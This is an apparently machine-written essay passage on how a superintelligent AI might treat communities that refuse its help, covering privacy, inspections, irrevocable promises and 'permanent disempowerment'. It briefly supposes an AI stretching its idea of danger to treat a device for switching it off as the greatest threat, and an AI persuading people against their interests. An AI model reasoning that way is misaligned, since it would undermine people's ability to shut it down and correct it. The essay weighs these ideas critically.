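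A community that was shrinking faster would have a reason to hide from its members how to leave. The AI could tell every young adult about life outside, but it might persuade nearly all of them to go. Former members could tell them instead, as long as the AI didn't choose the speakers or write their speeches.

Safety is harder to reconcile with leaving people alone. White noted that the Amish did not substantially threaten public safety, and that the legal analysis would have been very different if they had. Suppose Fay moves into the refusers' valley and keeps building her AI, while a neighbour breeds a virus. Patrols at the boundary might not find either project until it was too late, so somebody would have to look inside the valley.

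One answer is to let each community choose between powerful tools and privacy. The AI would promise to stay out of any valley that had no laboratories or large computers, and could check the valley's electricity use from outside. A valley that wanted such equipment would have to accept inspections. The Amish would give up little, but Fay would have to let inspectors into her garage, and they might not allow her to finish. The AI would also need a definition of danger that it couldn't stretch to cover everything it disliked. Otherwise, it might decide that a device for switching it off, which Cleo wants, was the most dangerous thing anyone could build.

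### Living by the AI's permission

Ben's place on Earth gives him what he asked for. Dov can have a house, good doctors and any amount of sunlight, but he can't have what he wants, because the arrangement exists partly to keep Ana safe from people like him. The AI would also have to protect anyone who lived with him, especially a child, so it could not leave his household entirely alone.

Cleo could have a valley that no machine ever entered, but she would know that the AI had drawn its boundary and would decide what happened if the people living there needed more land. The Sentinelese, unlike Cleo, may not know about the policy that governs how they are treated. The Anthropological Survey of India drafted it with no way to consult them.

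There is an old argument that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could change his mind at any time. Readers discussing Christiano's exchange with Soares disagreed about something similar. One argued that Superman in effect rules Earth, even if he only rescues people and catches criminals, because nobody could refuse his demands. Another answered that he doesn't rule anyone just by being powerful. Cleo would agree with the first reader, and Ben could agree with the second.

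A person who refuses the AI's help might live by its permission to a greater degree than she ever lived by her government's. The government could have taken her house, but governments depend on people who pay taxes, obey orders and vote, and if one became unbearable she might be able to move to another country. The AI would not need anyone's cooperation, and it might control everywhere she could go.

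*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a gentler comparison, between a superintelligence and the laws of physics. People obey those laws in every detail without being coerced by them, and a superintelligence could likewise set the conditions of life and leave people to make their own decisions. It could let them keep some autonomy because they were there first, even if it could replace them with something better. That would protect Ben from the 17 trillion newcomers.

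Unlike gravity, though, the AI could decide to treat Ben differently next year. Its makers might prevent this by building in a promise it could never revoke. Ben would then have a right to his home, which is much closer to being left alone than having the AI's permission to stay. But nobody could correct a mistake in the promise, as Yudkowsky warned about fixed spheres.

The essay calls such a future permanent disempowerment, even if life in it is excellent, because people's small share of resources would keep them from ever becoming as powerful as the strongest AIs. Ben doesn't want that much power, so he might live happily under the promise and seldom think about it. Cleo, however, never wanted a machine to be in a position to make such a promise.
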